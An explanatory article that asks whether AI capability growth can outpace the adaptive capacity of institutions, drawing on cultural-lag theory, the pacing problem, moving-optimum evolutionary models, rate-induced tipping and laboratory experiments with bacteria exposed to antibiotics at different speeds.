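# The Speed of AI Progress and the Capacity of Social Institutions to Adapt

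## What does it mean for AI to outpace society?

Artificial intelligence (AI) outpaces society when the abilities of AI systems grow faster than laws, schools, courts and labour markets can adjust. Sociologists raised the same concern about earlier technologies in the 1920s, and legal scholars now call it the "pacing problem". In ecology, a population of plants or animals can survive a large environmental change that happens slowly but die out if the same change happens quickly. If societies are similar, the speed of AI progress is a danger in itself, in addition to any dangers from highly capable AI. If they are not, the effect on society depends on what AI can do, and how quickly it gained those abilities makes little difference.

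### Level, rate and lag

Suppose a secondary school's leaving examination includes essays that pupils write at home. Universities and employers rely on the grades, which rest on the assumption that the pupils wrote the essays themselves. For most of the school's history, nobody needed to state that assumption.

The level of capability is what AI systems can do at a given time. For the school, the relevant capability is how good an essay a chatbot can write on request. The rate of capability growth is how much the level rises per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. If the best chatbot essay earns 40 marks one year, 50 the next and 60 the year after, the level is rising at a steady rate. If it earns 40, 50 and then 70, growth is accelerating.

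Real AI systems have no such simple scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model can compress text after the first stage of its training. It leaves out the second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so it captures only part of what a finished system can do. Any claim about how fast AI is progressing, or whether progress is accelerating, can be no more reliable than the scale it uses.

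An institution is a durable set of rules and the organisation that applies them. Here, the rules are the examination regulations, and the organisation is the school and examining board that run them. Adaptive capacity is an institution's ability to adjust to a change while continuing to function. A school with high adaptive capacity can move essays into a supervised hall, add a spoken examination and retrain its teachers while still issuing grades that universities trust. Lag is the gap between an institution's current state and what present conditions require. The school had almost no lag when software could only correct spelling, but the lag grew once a chatbot could write a passing essay, because the regulations still suited the earlier conditions.

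People often state lag in years, which can confuse how far an institution is behind AI with how long it takes to respond. Suppose the school always needs three years to change its examination. If chatbot essays improve by 10 marks a year, the regulations in force always suit chatbots 30 marks weaker than the ones pupils are using. At 20 marks a year the gap is 60, although the school works as fast as before. In symbols, if AI improves at a steady rate *v* and the institution responds after a fixed delay *τ*, the lag is *L* = *vτ*. A wider gap may therefore mean that AI is improving faster or that the institution has become slower, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

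### Three different claims

People who say that AI is outpacing society may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most common claim is that the lag keeps growing, so that each year the examination fits the available chatbots worse than the year before. To establish this, a researcher would have to measure both what conditions require and what the institution does, repeatedly and on a common scale, and find that the gap is widening. A collection of outdated rules shows only that lags exist, which they presumably did in every period. Under the formula above, the lag is constant if AI improves steadily and the school's delay stays the same, so it grows only if progress accelerates or the delay lengthens. A growing lag does not necessarily amount to failure. If the home essay counts for a twentieth of the final grade, the school can fall further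 behind for years without much harm to anyone.

A stronger claim is that there is a critical rate, the fastest sustained change that an institution can follow without failing. Below that rate, the school lags behind the chatbots, but teachers notice the mismatch, universities complain, and the board revises the regulations often enough to keep the lag from growing. Above it, each revision is out of date on the day it takes effect, the lag keeps growing, and universities eventually stop looking at the grades. Ecologists have mathematical models of such thresholds for evolving populations. For institutions, the evidence would have to come from comparisons in which the total change is the same and only the speed differs, such as two school systems that end up facing identical chatbots, one after ten years and the other after two. Otherwise, a failure under fast change might be due to the size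 of the change. Researchers would also have to define failure in advance, then check whether failures set in above a particular speed or simply become somewhat more frequent as speed rises.

Rapid progress might also do harm by removing the intermediate steps through which institutions would have adapted. Suppose AI tools first correct grammar, then draft paragraphs, then write whole essays, and finally write essays in the pupil's own style, complete with plausible rough drafts. Over fifteen years, a school could learn something at each stage. Teachers might start asking to see drafts, find that this helps, and later find out why it has stopped helping. If all four stages pass within a single school year, the examining board meets the last with no experience of the others, and extra time afterwards may not make up for that. Supporting this claim would require historical evidence that later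 adjustments grew out of earlier ones, and that institutions that met a technology in stages coped better than those that met only the mature version. If latecomers do just as well by copying other people's solutions, the missing steps did not matter.

The distinction affects how much slowing AI progress would help. Suppose progress slowed by a fifth. If the only problem is the size of the lag, the slowdown would bring proportionate relief whatever the initial speed. If there is a critical rate, the slowdown could save an institution facing progress just above that rate, but would do far less for one facing progress well below it. If the problem is missing steps, releasing new abilities in stages might help more than a uniform slowdown.

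### Earlier versions of the idea

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn gave the idea its best-known early form in *Social Change* (1922), where he called it cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, which is physical things such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, which is the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to those things. He thought that in modern times material culture usually changes first. The old adaptive culture then persists for a while in conditions it no longer suits, which Ogburn called a period of maladjustment.

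Ogburn measured a lag by dating the change in conditions and the change in the rules, then counting the years between them. Americans had cleared their forests freely while wood was plentiful. He judged that a broad conservation policy was due some time after the Civil War, as industry and railways spread, but he found none before 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. He admitted that both dates were hard to place. His fullest case was industrial accidents. Machines were injuring many workers while the law still required an injured worker to sue the employer, and legal costs took between a tenth and a half of court awards. Only later did American states pass laws that paid compensation almost automatically. *Social Change*, an early review of the book, lists compulsory schooling among the late adjustments to industrial life, so the school in the example exists partly because of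 an earlier lag.

Several of Ogburn's reasons for delay would apply to that school now. Most state legislatures of his day met only every two years, and the people who needed a reform were often not the ones who would have to pay for it. A rule may also be suited to several conditions, and those that haven't changed are then a reason to keep it. For example, essays written at home teach pupils to read widely and write at length, and they still do so for honest pupils after the grade has stopped being informative.

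Ogburn also believed that lags would accumulate, perhaps until a society replaced many old rules at once in a revolution. According to the memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn*, he reasoned that inventions combine elements of existing culture, so a larger stock of elements allows more combinations and growth tends to be exponential. However, he documented only individual lags. He left out a wider statistical test for lack of space, and he noted that people can live through considerable maladjustment.

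In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler described the stress and disorientation that people experience from "too much change in too short a time". He credited Ogburn with showing how strain arises when parts of society change at different speeds, and added a second comparison, between the pace of change around people and the limited pace at which they can respond. He argued that the rate of change has effects apart from its direction. He came close to asserting that there is a critical rate, and predicted a massive breakdown unless people learned to control the pace. But he conceded that little was known about the human ability to adapt, and so left open where the limit lies.

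A reply written a year later, also called *Future Shock* (1971), argued that technology had changed daily life faster between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before 1971, and that the recent stress owed much to social, political and ideological change. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a futurist looking back on Toffler's book thought people had more capacity to absorb change than Toffler had expected, though he could see a case for the other side. It is hard to say what would refute Toffler, because he didn't specify how fast change must be for breakdown to begin.

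*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the argument about timing that the British historian of science David Collingridge made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming while they can still change the technology. In its early years they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, other technologies have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design and use would have been easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or lead in petrol.

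This dilemma of control exists at any speed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to change. Rapid diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, worsens the dilemma if it shortens the period in which people know of a harm and can still easily correct it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that judging how much of it is worth paying for requires some foresight about the technology.

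Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies the dilemma to AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see serious risks coming but not the exact form they would take, so a law written then might have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Once the dangers are clear, he argues, the legislature may need several years to act, and AI can change beyond recognition in that time.

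Legal scholars already called this mismatch the pacing problem, which Gary Marchant and others described in 2011 as having two parts. First, legislators tend to write laws as if conditions will not change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress created a graduated scale of duties for areas with polluted air and tied it to the ozone standard then in force, although the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed. Second, the legal system has been slowing down. Agencies must complete more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and a legislature that has dealt with a subject once may not return to it for decades.

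Marchant makes the plainest version of the claim that law is falling further behind technology, but the support for it is uneven. Counts of patents, scientific journals and gene sequences are fair evidence that technology was speeding up. The evidence that law was falling further behind is largely individual cases and the opinions of experts in the relevant fields, and scholars dispute how much rulemaking has slowed. Marchant thought it highly unlikely that anyone would slow science down, especially where a technology has economic or military value, and so looked for ways to make the law faster.

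### Does technology lead and society follow?

Cultural lag presupposes that technology moves first and society catches up. This is a form of technological determinism, which LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* divides into two kinds. Hard determinism holds that technology governs social structures, while soft determinism holds that technology drives progress but people may still decide the social outcome. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, treat technology and society as evolving together. They see the path innovation takes as a social choice, often made by established interests. Chatbots that write school essays exist because companies decided to train and sell them, investors paid for them, and governments allowed it. Saying only that schools are lagging leaves out those decisions and puts the whole duty to change on schools.

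Ogburn acknowledged that religion or science sometimes changes first, and that a society with enough foresight might adapt in advance, but he argued that such cases were the minority in modern times. For example, people adopted steam power because it was useful, not to suit a new social arrangement, and it then reshaped cities, work and the family.

The objection seems stronger against talk of "society" than of a particular institution. Our school had no say in what AI companies built, so it faces the chatbot as an outside condition. A national government that funds research and can regulate developers, however, has some influence over the speed to which it must adapt.

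The question is pressing in 2026 because AI capabilities appear to be growing faster than before. The outside evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's improvement on well-defined tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. Two months before METR's assessment, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up, the option that Marchant had set aside as unrealistic.

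## Why can the speed of a change matter as well as its size?

Ecologists answer this question with a model of a population that evolves towards a moving target. Great tits, for example, are small songbirds that feed their chicks mainly on caterpillars, which are plentiful for only a short time each spring. Pairs that lay their eggs at the right time raise more young. Warmer springs make the caterpillars appear earlier, so the best laying date moves earlier too. Daughters partly inherit their mothers' timing, so the average laying date also shifts over the generations. As long as the warming continues, the average stays somewhat behind the best date, and the birds' survival depends on the size of that gap.

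The optimum for a trait such as laying date is the value that produces the most surviving offspring. In a moving-optimum model, the optimum shifts steadily and the population evolves toward it. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande used such a model in 1993 to study how fast a change a population can survive. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) extended the model to include adjustments that individuals make during their own lives.

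### Why the lag stops growing

Suppose a population of birds lays its eggs at the optimal date, on average, and that date starts to move earlier. At first, birds that lay slightly early do only a little better than the average bird, so natural selection is weak and the population hardly evolves. The lag between the average laying date and the optimum therefore grows. As it grows, early layers gain a larger advantage, and the population evolves faster. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, describe how the population eventually evolves as fast as the optimum moves and follows it at a constant distance.

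In each generation, the average trait moves towards the optimum by the product of three quantities. One is the lag, *L*. Another is the strength of selection, *γ*, which measures how sharply survival and reproduction fall with distance from the optimum. The last is the genetic variance, *h*²*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the trait among individuals and *h*² is the share of it that comes from inherited differences. If a generation lasts *T* years, the population evolves by *h*²*σ*²*γL*/*T* a year. Setting this equal to *v*, the yearly movement that evolution has to match, gives the lag at which the population settles:

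*L* = *vT* / (*h*²*σ*²*γ*)

This has the same form as *L* = *vτ*, the formula for the school that always needs three years to change its examination. The school's delay *τ* was given, but here it equals *T*/(*h*²*σ*²*γ*), so it is shorter when generations are short, genetic variance is high and selection is strong.

### The fastest change a population can follow

A population can survive a constant lag as long as it can replace its losses. It would grow at a yearly rate *r*ₘₐₓ if its average trait were at the optimum. A lag of *L* lowers that rate by *γL*²/(2*T*), so doubling the lag quadruples the reduction in growth. The population therefore shrinks if the lag exceeds √(2 *r*ₘₐₓ *T* / *γ*).

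To turn this into a speed, let the environment change by a fixed amount each year, measured for instance in degrees. For each unit of environmental change the optimum moves by *B*, and individuals adjust by *b* without any genetic change. Evolution has to cover only the difference. Putting the largest bearable lag into the earlier formula and solving for the speed of the environment gives the result of Chevin and colleagues:

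critical rate = √(2 *r*ₘₐₓ *γ* / *T*) × *h*²*σ*² / |*B* − *b*|

The values below describe an imaginary population.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₘₐₓ | Yearly growth rate with the average trait at the optimum | 0.2 |
| *γ* | Strength of selection towards the optimum | 0.05 |
| *T* | Generation time: average age of parents when their young are born, in years | 2 |
| *h*²*σ*² | Genetic variance of the trait | 0.3 |
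| *B* | Movement of the optimum per unit of environmental change | 1 |
| *b* | Adjustment by individuals per unit of environmental change | 0 |

The square root is 0.1, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives a critical rate of 0.03 units a year. At other speeds, the population would settle as follows.

| Environmental change per year | Lag once settled | Yearly growth rate at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
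| 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 5.3 | −0.16 |

Even at 0.04 the lag levels off, but at that lag the population shrinks every year until it dies out, although it is evolving faster than any surviving population in the table. All its members, even the best suited, are now too far from the optimum to leave enough offspring. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a lack of genetic variance is a cause only in the last stages.

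The decline also comes late, because the lag builds up slowly (*τ* is about 133 years in the example). If the environment starts to change by 0.04 units a year, the population keeps growing for about 185 years before the lag passes 4 and numbers begin to fall. During the first 100 years of the change, an observer would see a healthy population adapting faster and faster.

A longer generation time can lower the critical rate in two ways. Raising *T* from 2 to 8 years by itself halves the rate to 0.015. Chevin and colleagues note that species with longer generations also tend to grow more slowly, with *r*ₘₐₓ falling roughly in inverse proportion to *T*. Lowering *r*ₘₐₓ to 0.05 as well brings the critical rate down to 0.0075, a quarter of its original value. In *How will mosquitoes adapt to climate warming?* (2021), Couper, Farner and colleagues apply the same formula to mosquitoes, which live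 for about three months at most. They conclude that short generations and rapid growth favour adaptation, but they could not calculate a reliable critical rate, partly because they found no measurements of how much heat tolerance varies within a mosquito population.

Under weak selection, a mismatch does little harm, but the population evolves slowly and ends up further behind. In the formula, stronger selection always raises the critical rate. Kopp and Matuszewski note, however, that selection can be so strong that ordinary variation around the optimum already kills many individuals, which leaves less population growth to offset further losses. The population can therefore follow the fastest change when selection is fairly strong but not extreme.

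All this applies to an optimum that moves at a steady speed. If the optimum keeps accelerating, the population's lag behind it never becomes constant. In *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments*, Roques, Patout and colleagues (2020) derived a population's average fitness for almost any pattern of change. Much of the loss in fitness depends on the squared distance between the optimum's current position and a weighted average of its past positions. Under continuing acceleration, that distance grows without limit, and adaptation eventually fails however well the population coped at the start.

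### Adjusting without evolving

Plasticity, *b* in the formula, is adjustment within an individual's lifetime, without genetic change. A female great tit shows plasticity when she lays earlier in a warm spring than she did in a cold one. Plasticity can have a very large effect because it reduces the amount of change that has to come from evolution. If individuals in the imaginary population made half of the necessary adjustment themselves (*b* = 0.5), the critical rate would double to 0.06.

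Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, applied the formula to 51 years of records on great tits in Wytham Woods near Oxford. For each degree of spring warming, caterpillar numbers peaked 5.30 days earlier and individual females laid 4.98 days earlier, which left only 0.32 days per degree for evolution to make up. With a genetic variance of 2.62, selection of 0.0061, a generation time of 1.81 years and a growth rate of 0.49, the critical rate is 0.47°C a year, well above the 0.030°C a year projected for the site under high emissions. Without plasticity, the critical rate would be 0.028°C a year, just below the projection, and Vedder and colleagues estimated that the probability of extinction would rise from 0.1 to 60 per cent.

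The figure of 0.47°C a year is hard to take literally. After ten years at that rate, springs would be 4.7°C warmer and the caterpillars about 25 days earlier, far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed these birds adjusting. The difference of 0.32 days is also smaller than the margin of error on either of the two slopes used to calculate it. Vedder and colleagues allowed for that uncertainty and still found very little risk at the projected rate of warming, so the finding of low risk is more reliable than the exact figure. Their calculation without plasticity may be too favourable. *Evolutionary rescue from climate change* (Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy, 2023) includes an extra factor of one half in its version of the formula, because only females lay eggs and so selection on laying date acts only through them. That would reduce the 0.028 to 0.014°C a year.

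Plasticity also has drawbacks and limits. Chevin and colleagues mention that organisms must maintain the bodily machinery for it and gather information about the environment. If these burdens are heavy enough, a population can survive faster environmental change with moderate plasticity than with high plasticity. Many plastic responses reach a physical maximum, after which any further adaptation has to come from evolution.

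Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, left plasticity out for reasons of this kind and asked what evolution could do alone. They simulated almost 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species, and exposed each to an optimum trait value that moved steadily. Only 5.1 per cent survived all 240,000 generations. That figure depends on the range of speeds they chose to simulate, so it doesn't estimate how many real species would survive. The more informative result is that the survivors could follow an optimum moving at about 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, well below the 10 per cent that earlier researchers had treated as a typical maximum.

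### The same change all at once

The critical rate describes change that goes on indefinitely, but speed also matters when the total change is limited. Suppose the optimum in the imaginary population moves 8 units and then stops. If the move is spread over 400 years, at 0.02 units a year, the lag never exceeds 2.7 and the population could grow throughout. If all 8 units come at once, the lag starts at 8, twice what the population can bear. Evolution would need about 92 years to halve the lag, and a population that began with 10,000 members would be extinct long before then.

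A smaller sudden shift, of 5 units, would cut the population from 10,000 to about 2,100 before it had evolved far enough to grow again. A shift of 6 units would cut it to about 29, few enough that a bad season could kill them all. A shift of less than 4 units never makes the population shrink, however suddenly it comes, so speed matters only for changes above a certain size.

Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt analysed sudden change in 1995 and introduced the term evolutionary rescue, the survival, through evolution, of a population that would otherwise have died out. They found that rescue requires a population that is large at the start and not too poorly adapted to the new conditions. Its numbers fall and then recover, following a U-shaped curve. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) derives this curve for cases in which a single gene variant makes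 the difference, as in some insects' resistance to insecticides. The curve adds the falling number of ordinary individuals to the growing number of descendants of the few that carry the useful variant.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000, ordinary individuals decline by 1 per cent per generation and carriers of a beneficial variant increase by 1 per cent. By the formula of Orr and Unckless, the population, if rescued, reaches its lowest point of about 1,400 after some 265 generations. But a single carrier has only about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, because the variant is usually lost at random while it is still rare. The odds are better if the population starts with several carriers or is large enough to produce new ones by mutation.

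After a sudden change, a population can shrink for a time and still recover, because the optimum has stopped moving. Under sustained change, Kopp and Matuszewski explain, the population has to keep its growth positive throughout, because the optimum will have moved again by the time the population recovers from a decline.

A change that lasts for a while and then stops falls between the two. If the optimum moves 8 units at 0.04 a year, the change takes 200 years. The lag rises slightly above 4 only near the end, so the population survives a speed above its critical rate. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, studied how long a change must last for its speed to determine survival. In their model, a population needs roughly 500 time steps to adapt. If a change ends much sooner than that, the population has no time to evolve, and its survival depends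 on the total size of the change. Survival depends on the rate when the change lasts longer.

### How fast and how far

Slowing a change helps only if the population could adapt given more time. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, distinguish soft limits from hard ones. A soft limit restricts how fast a population can adapt. Low genetic variance is an example, because a population with little variance can still reach a distant optimum but needs more generations. A hard limit restricts how far a population can adapt at any speed. It arises when no combination of gene variants that already exist or could easily arise by mutation would suit the new conditions. For instance, an animal's body may be unable to combine two features that the new environment demands unless a rare innovation makes it possible.

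A population can reach a hard limit and still survive. Chevin and Bridle describe populations that evolve fast enough to recover from a shock but level off below their original size, because even the best available trait is less successful in the new environment. More time would have made the decline shallower here, but it would not have raised the final level.

The basic moving-optimum model contains only soft limits, so a population can follow the optimum forever if the optimum moves more slowly than the critical rate. No real species could do this. Pagel and colleagues simulated survivors that would have changed by thousands of standard deviations, but they do not suggest that this happens in nature. For real species, a critical rate can at best hold over the range in which the trait can still change.

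The model also assumes that genetic variance is constant. *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022) notes that this assumption is common, but that a population lagging behind its optimum may develop a lopsided distribution of traits. The assumption matters because the critical rate is proportional to genetic variance. If the variance in the imaginary population fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the critical rate would fall from 0.03 to 0.02, and a previously safe change of 0.025 units a year would become fatal.

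Jitka Polechová of the University of Vienna shows how this can happen in *Evolution of Species' Range and Niche in Changing Environments* (2026), a mathematical study of species spread over a varied landscape. As the environment changes, local populations become less suited to it and shrink. In a small population, chance has more influence on which gene variants survive, so useful ones disappear more often. The population then adapts more slowly, becomes even less suited to its environment, and shrinks further. Beyond a threshold, the species abruptly loses the edges of its range or breaks up into separate pockets, even though the environment has changed only gradually. The threshold depends on the speed of the change, how much conditions vary across the range, and the number of neighbours among whom genes circulate. Movement between local populations brings lost variants back and can keep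 a species from crossing the threshold. The result is theoretical, not an observed collapse, but its predictions can be tested on real species.

Selection may also have a maximum strength. In the basic model, selection strengthens in proportion to the lag, however large the lag becomes, so the lag always stops growing eventually. But far from the optimum, nearly all individuals may do about equally badly. If the population then falls further behind, the individuals closest to the optimum gain little extra advantage, and evolution no longer speeds up. If the optimum moves faster than this maximum speed of evolution, the lag keeps growing. Chevin and Bridle call the point where this begins an evolutionary tipping point, beyond which maladaptation increases without bound and leads to extinction.

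*Failure of the fittest* (2026) describes a similar limit on how fast asexual organisms can adapt. When the environment changes fast enough, the best-suited type disappears from the population, and even the fittest remaining individuals are behind the optimum. If the environment changes faster still, the loss from lagging grows, but the population adapts no faster.

### Collapse caused by speed alone

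Mathematicians have found the same pattern in systems that do not evolve. In rate-induced tipping, a system collapses because conditions change too fast, even though it would be stable at every level they pass through if conditions stayed there. In 2012 Peter Ashwin and others distinguished this from two better-known routes to collapse. In one, conditions pass a level beyond which the system's normal state is no longer stable. In the other, a random shock knocks the system out of that state.

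Their simplest example is an equation for a system whose state is *x*, in conditions that change at speed *r*:

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *rt*)² − *μ*

Here *t* is time and *μ* is a positive constant. If the conditions stopped changing at any moment, the system would have a stable resting state at *x* = −*rt* − √*μ*. No level of the conditions is dangerous, therefore, but the resting state keeps moving. It is easier to see what follows if we measure the system's position relative to the changing conditions, as *y* = *x* + *rt*. The equation then becomes

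d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *μ* + *r*

The system can keep up only if some value of *y* makes the right-hand side zero, which requires *y*² = *μ* − *r*. A stable solution exists as long as *r* is below *μ*. With *μ* = 1 and no change in conditions, *y* rests at −1. At a speed of 0.75, it settles at −0.5, so the system lags by half a unit but remains stable. At a speed of 1.2, the right-hand side is at least 0.2 whatever the value of *y*, so *y* increases without limit. This happens because the system can move back towards its resting state at a speed of at most *μ*, and the resting state is moving faster than that.

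van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, give a biological example, a model of cyanobacteria growing in a laboratory vessel. These microbes need light, but too much of it damages them. A dense population protects itself because its members shade one another. Van der Bolt and van Nes started the model in dim light, with few cells, and raised the light intensity from 100 to 800 units. When the light rose slowly, the population grew, produced more shade and thrived at 800. When it rose quickly, the cells could not multiply fast enough to shade themselves, and the population collapsed. The critical rate was about 50 units a day. An increase spread over slightly more than two weeks was harmless, and one completed slightly sooner was fatal, with the same light at the start and the end.

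The speed of a change can cause a system to collapse only if an instant jump to the final conditions would leave it closer to collapse than to recovery, as in the cyanobacteria model. If the system would recover from that jump, a more gradual version of the same change will normally be safe too. Randomness can make the critical rate a less exact threshold. Van der Bolt and van Nes also ran the model just below that rate with random fluctuations in the light, and they expect collapses to become more likely where fluctuations become more persistent.

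Evolution can make an ecosystem sensitive to how fast environmental stress rises, not only to how high it gets. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, modelled a population that dies out if its numbers fall too low. Without evolution, the population collapsed whenever stress exceeded 1.95 on the model's scale, however quickly it rose. With evolution, the population could withstand stress of up to 2.2, but only if it had time to adapt. It survived when stress rose to 2 over 100 days but collapsed when the same rise took 50 days. Speed affected survival only between 1.95 and 2.2, and within that range populations with more genetic variance could withstand faster change.

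In one version of the model, with different costs of adaptation, fast change still made the population crash, but only temporarily. The few survivors kept evolving until the population could grow again, even though the stress had not eased.

Arnscheidt and Rothman connect this work to the older theory of evolutionary rescue, in which a population avoids extinction by adapting to a changed environment. They argue that a failed rescue is a case of rate-induced tipping. In one simulation, they moved the trait value best suited to the environment by 3 units. When the move took 1,200 time steps, the population evolved in time and recovered; when it took 1,000, the population died out. A more detailed simulation, in which individuals are born, compete and die by chance, produced nearly the same threshold behaviour. They suggest that human societies may be vulnerable in the same way, although neither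 model includes anything like an institution.

### Why there may be no warning

Ecologists have developed statistical signals meant to reveal an approaching collapse. Many rely on the observation that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its normal state loses stability. A lake close to its limit, for example, takes longer to return to normal after a storm. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that slower recovery makes successive measurements more similar to each other. Measurements also vary more widely overall, because new disturbances arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones.

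These signals may not appear before rate-induced tipping. In Ashwin's equation, the resting state is equally stable at every level of the conditions. A researcher who held the conditions still at a series of levels would find that the system recovered at the same speed each time, even at levels where a fast-changing system would already have collapsed. Recovery does slow down if *r* itself rises gradually towards *μ*, so a gradual acceleration might give some warning. But if the change is too fast from the start, the system has no stable state to return to, so there is no gradual loss of stability to measure.

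The signals are imperfect even for the collapses they suit best. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that they can also precede harmless transitions, require long and detailed records, and do not indicate when a collapse will come. Watching the trait itself is not a safe substitute. Pagel and colleagues warn that a population may change steadily in the right direction, and so appear to be keeping up, while falling further behind an optimum that nobody has measured.

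## What have experiments on the speed of environmental change found?

In most experiments with microbes, populations survive a harmful change more often when it comes slowly. Researchers can start hundreds of nearly identical populations in a laboratory and change their conditions by the same amount at different speeds. This separates the speed of a change from its size, which studies of wild populations can rarely do. A few studies have found that slower change can be worse, and they help explain when extra time is useful.

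### One antibiotic dose, three speeds

Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, exposed populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin. The final dose was the same, but 801 populations received it suddenly, 270 after a moderately fast increase and 184 after a gradual one. Bell (2017) reports in *Evolutionary Rescue*, a review of the field, that very few of the suddenly exposed populations survived, most of the gradual group did, and the moderate group fell in between.

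One reason is that more bacteria survive when the dose rises slowly, so a useful mutation has more chances to appear. Lindsey and colleagues found a second, genetic reason. The few survivors of sudden exposure had a single mutation in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, while survivors of the gradual increase usually had two or more mutations.

To find out what each mutation did, the team engineered bacteria that each carried one mutation. According to the University of Washington, where the team worked, some mutations helped only at lower doses and could not save a population at the highest dose, but they made it possible for a second mutation to provide strong resistance. Bell adds that the mutations depended heavily on one another, so the most resistant type could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones.

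Suppose ordinary bacteria tolerate an antibiotic dose of 1. One mutation raises this limit to 10, and a second raises it to 100 but is useless without the first. If the dose rises gradually, the first mutation spreads while the dose is between 1 and 10. By the time the dose passes 10, there are millions of carriers in which the second mutation can arise. A sudden jump to 100 kills carriers of the first mutation along with the other bacteria, before they can multiply and acquire the second.

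Speed can also affect how well the survivors do. In *Adaptation to Different Rates of Environmental Change in Chlamydomonas*, Collins and de Meaux (2009) grew populations of a single-celled alga for more than 200 generations. Populations that faced a slow change ended up growing faster than those that faced a sudden change of the same size, and adapting harmed them less. Mutations with large effects spread early under sudden change, while those under slow change seem to have had smaller effects. Collins and de Meaux think mutations with smaller effects may interfere less with an organism's other traits.

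### How fast is too fast for a bacterium?

In *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017) exposed *E. coli* to an antibiotic and raised the dose by 25, 50 or 100 per cent every day. They ran 24 separate lines of bacteria on each schedule, eight for each of three antibiotics. Every line on the 50 and 100 per cent schedules died out before the 14-day experiment ended.

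This doesn't yet show that speed killed them, because the faster schedules also led to much higher doses. On day 4, all the lines reached the dose that normally stops the original strain from growing. Ten more daily increases would multiply that dose by about 9 on the slowest schedule, 58 on the middle one and 1,024 on the fastest.

It is fairer to compare the lines at one fixed dose, and Jahn and colleagues used the clinical breakpoint, the concentration that separates susceptible from resistant infections. All the lines on the 25 and 50 per cent schedules reached it, but only 4 of the 24 on the 100 per cent schedule did. This large difference in outcome came with a difference of only about two days, since lines had about seven days to reach that dose on the 100 per cent schedule and about nine on the 50 per cent schedule. That looks more like a threshold than a gradual worsening, although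 three speeds are too few to locate one.

Jahn and colleagues also let four lines per antibiotic adapt at their own pace. Each day they exposed the bacteria to a range of doses and continued with those that grew at the highest. These lines show roughly how fast the strain could adapt, and the lines on fixed schedules died out whenever the dose rose above what all the self-paced lines could tolerate at that point. With the antibiotic amikacin, the last lines on the doubling schedule grew at 32 milligrams per litre on day 8 and then died. By day 14, the self-paced lines tolerated 512 milligrams per litre on average. The strain could therefore adapt to the dose that killed the doubling lines, but it needed more time than the doubling schedule allowed.

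The genetic results differ from those of Lindsey and colleagues. Among genes that mutated in more than one line, 89 per cent of those affected in the self-paced lines also mutated in lines on the fixed schedules. Faster and slower adaptation mostly involved the same genes, so fast change can apparently be fatal without closing off any particular route to resistance. However, the comparison excludes the doubling schedule because so few of its lines reached the breakpoint.

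### When sudden change is survivable

Many populations survive even a sudden lethal change, especially if they are large and genetically varied. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) added the antibiotic streptomycin all at once to larger and smaller populations of bacteria. Of the 48 larger populations, which had about seven times as many cells, 25 survived, compared with 3 of the 47 smaller ones. In a separate experiment, 40 per cent of populations grown from a single cell type survived, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of genetically mixed ones. Within the range tested, the dose did not significantly affect survival in either experiment.

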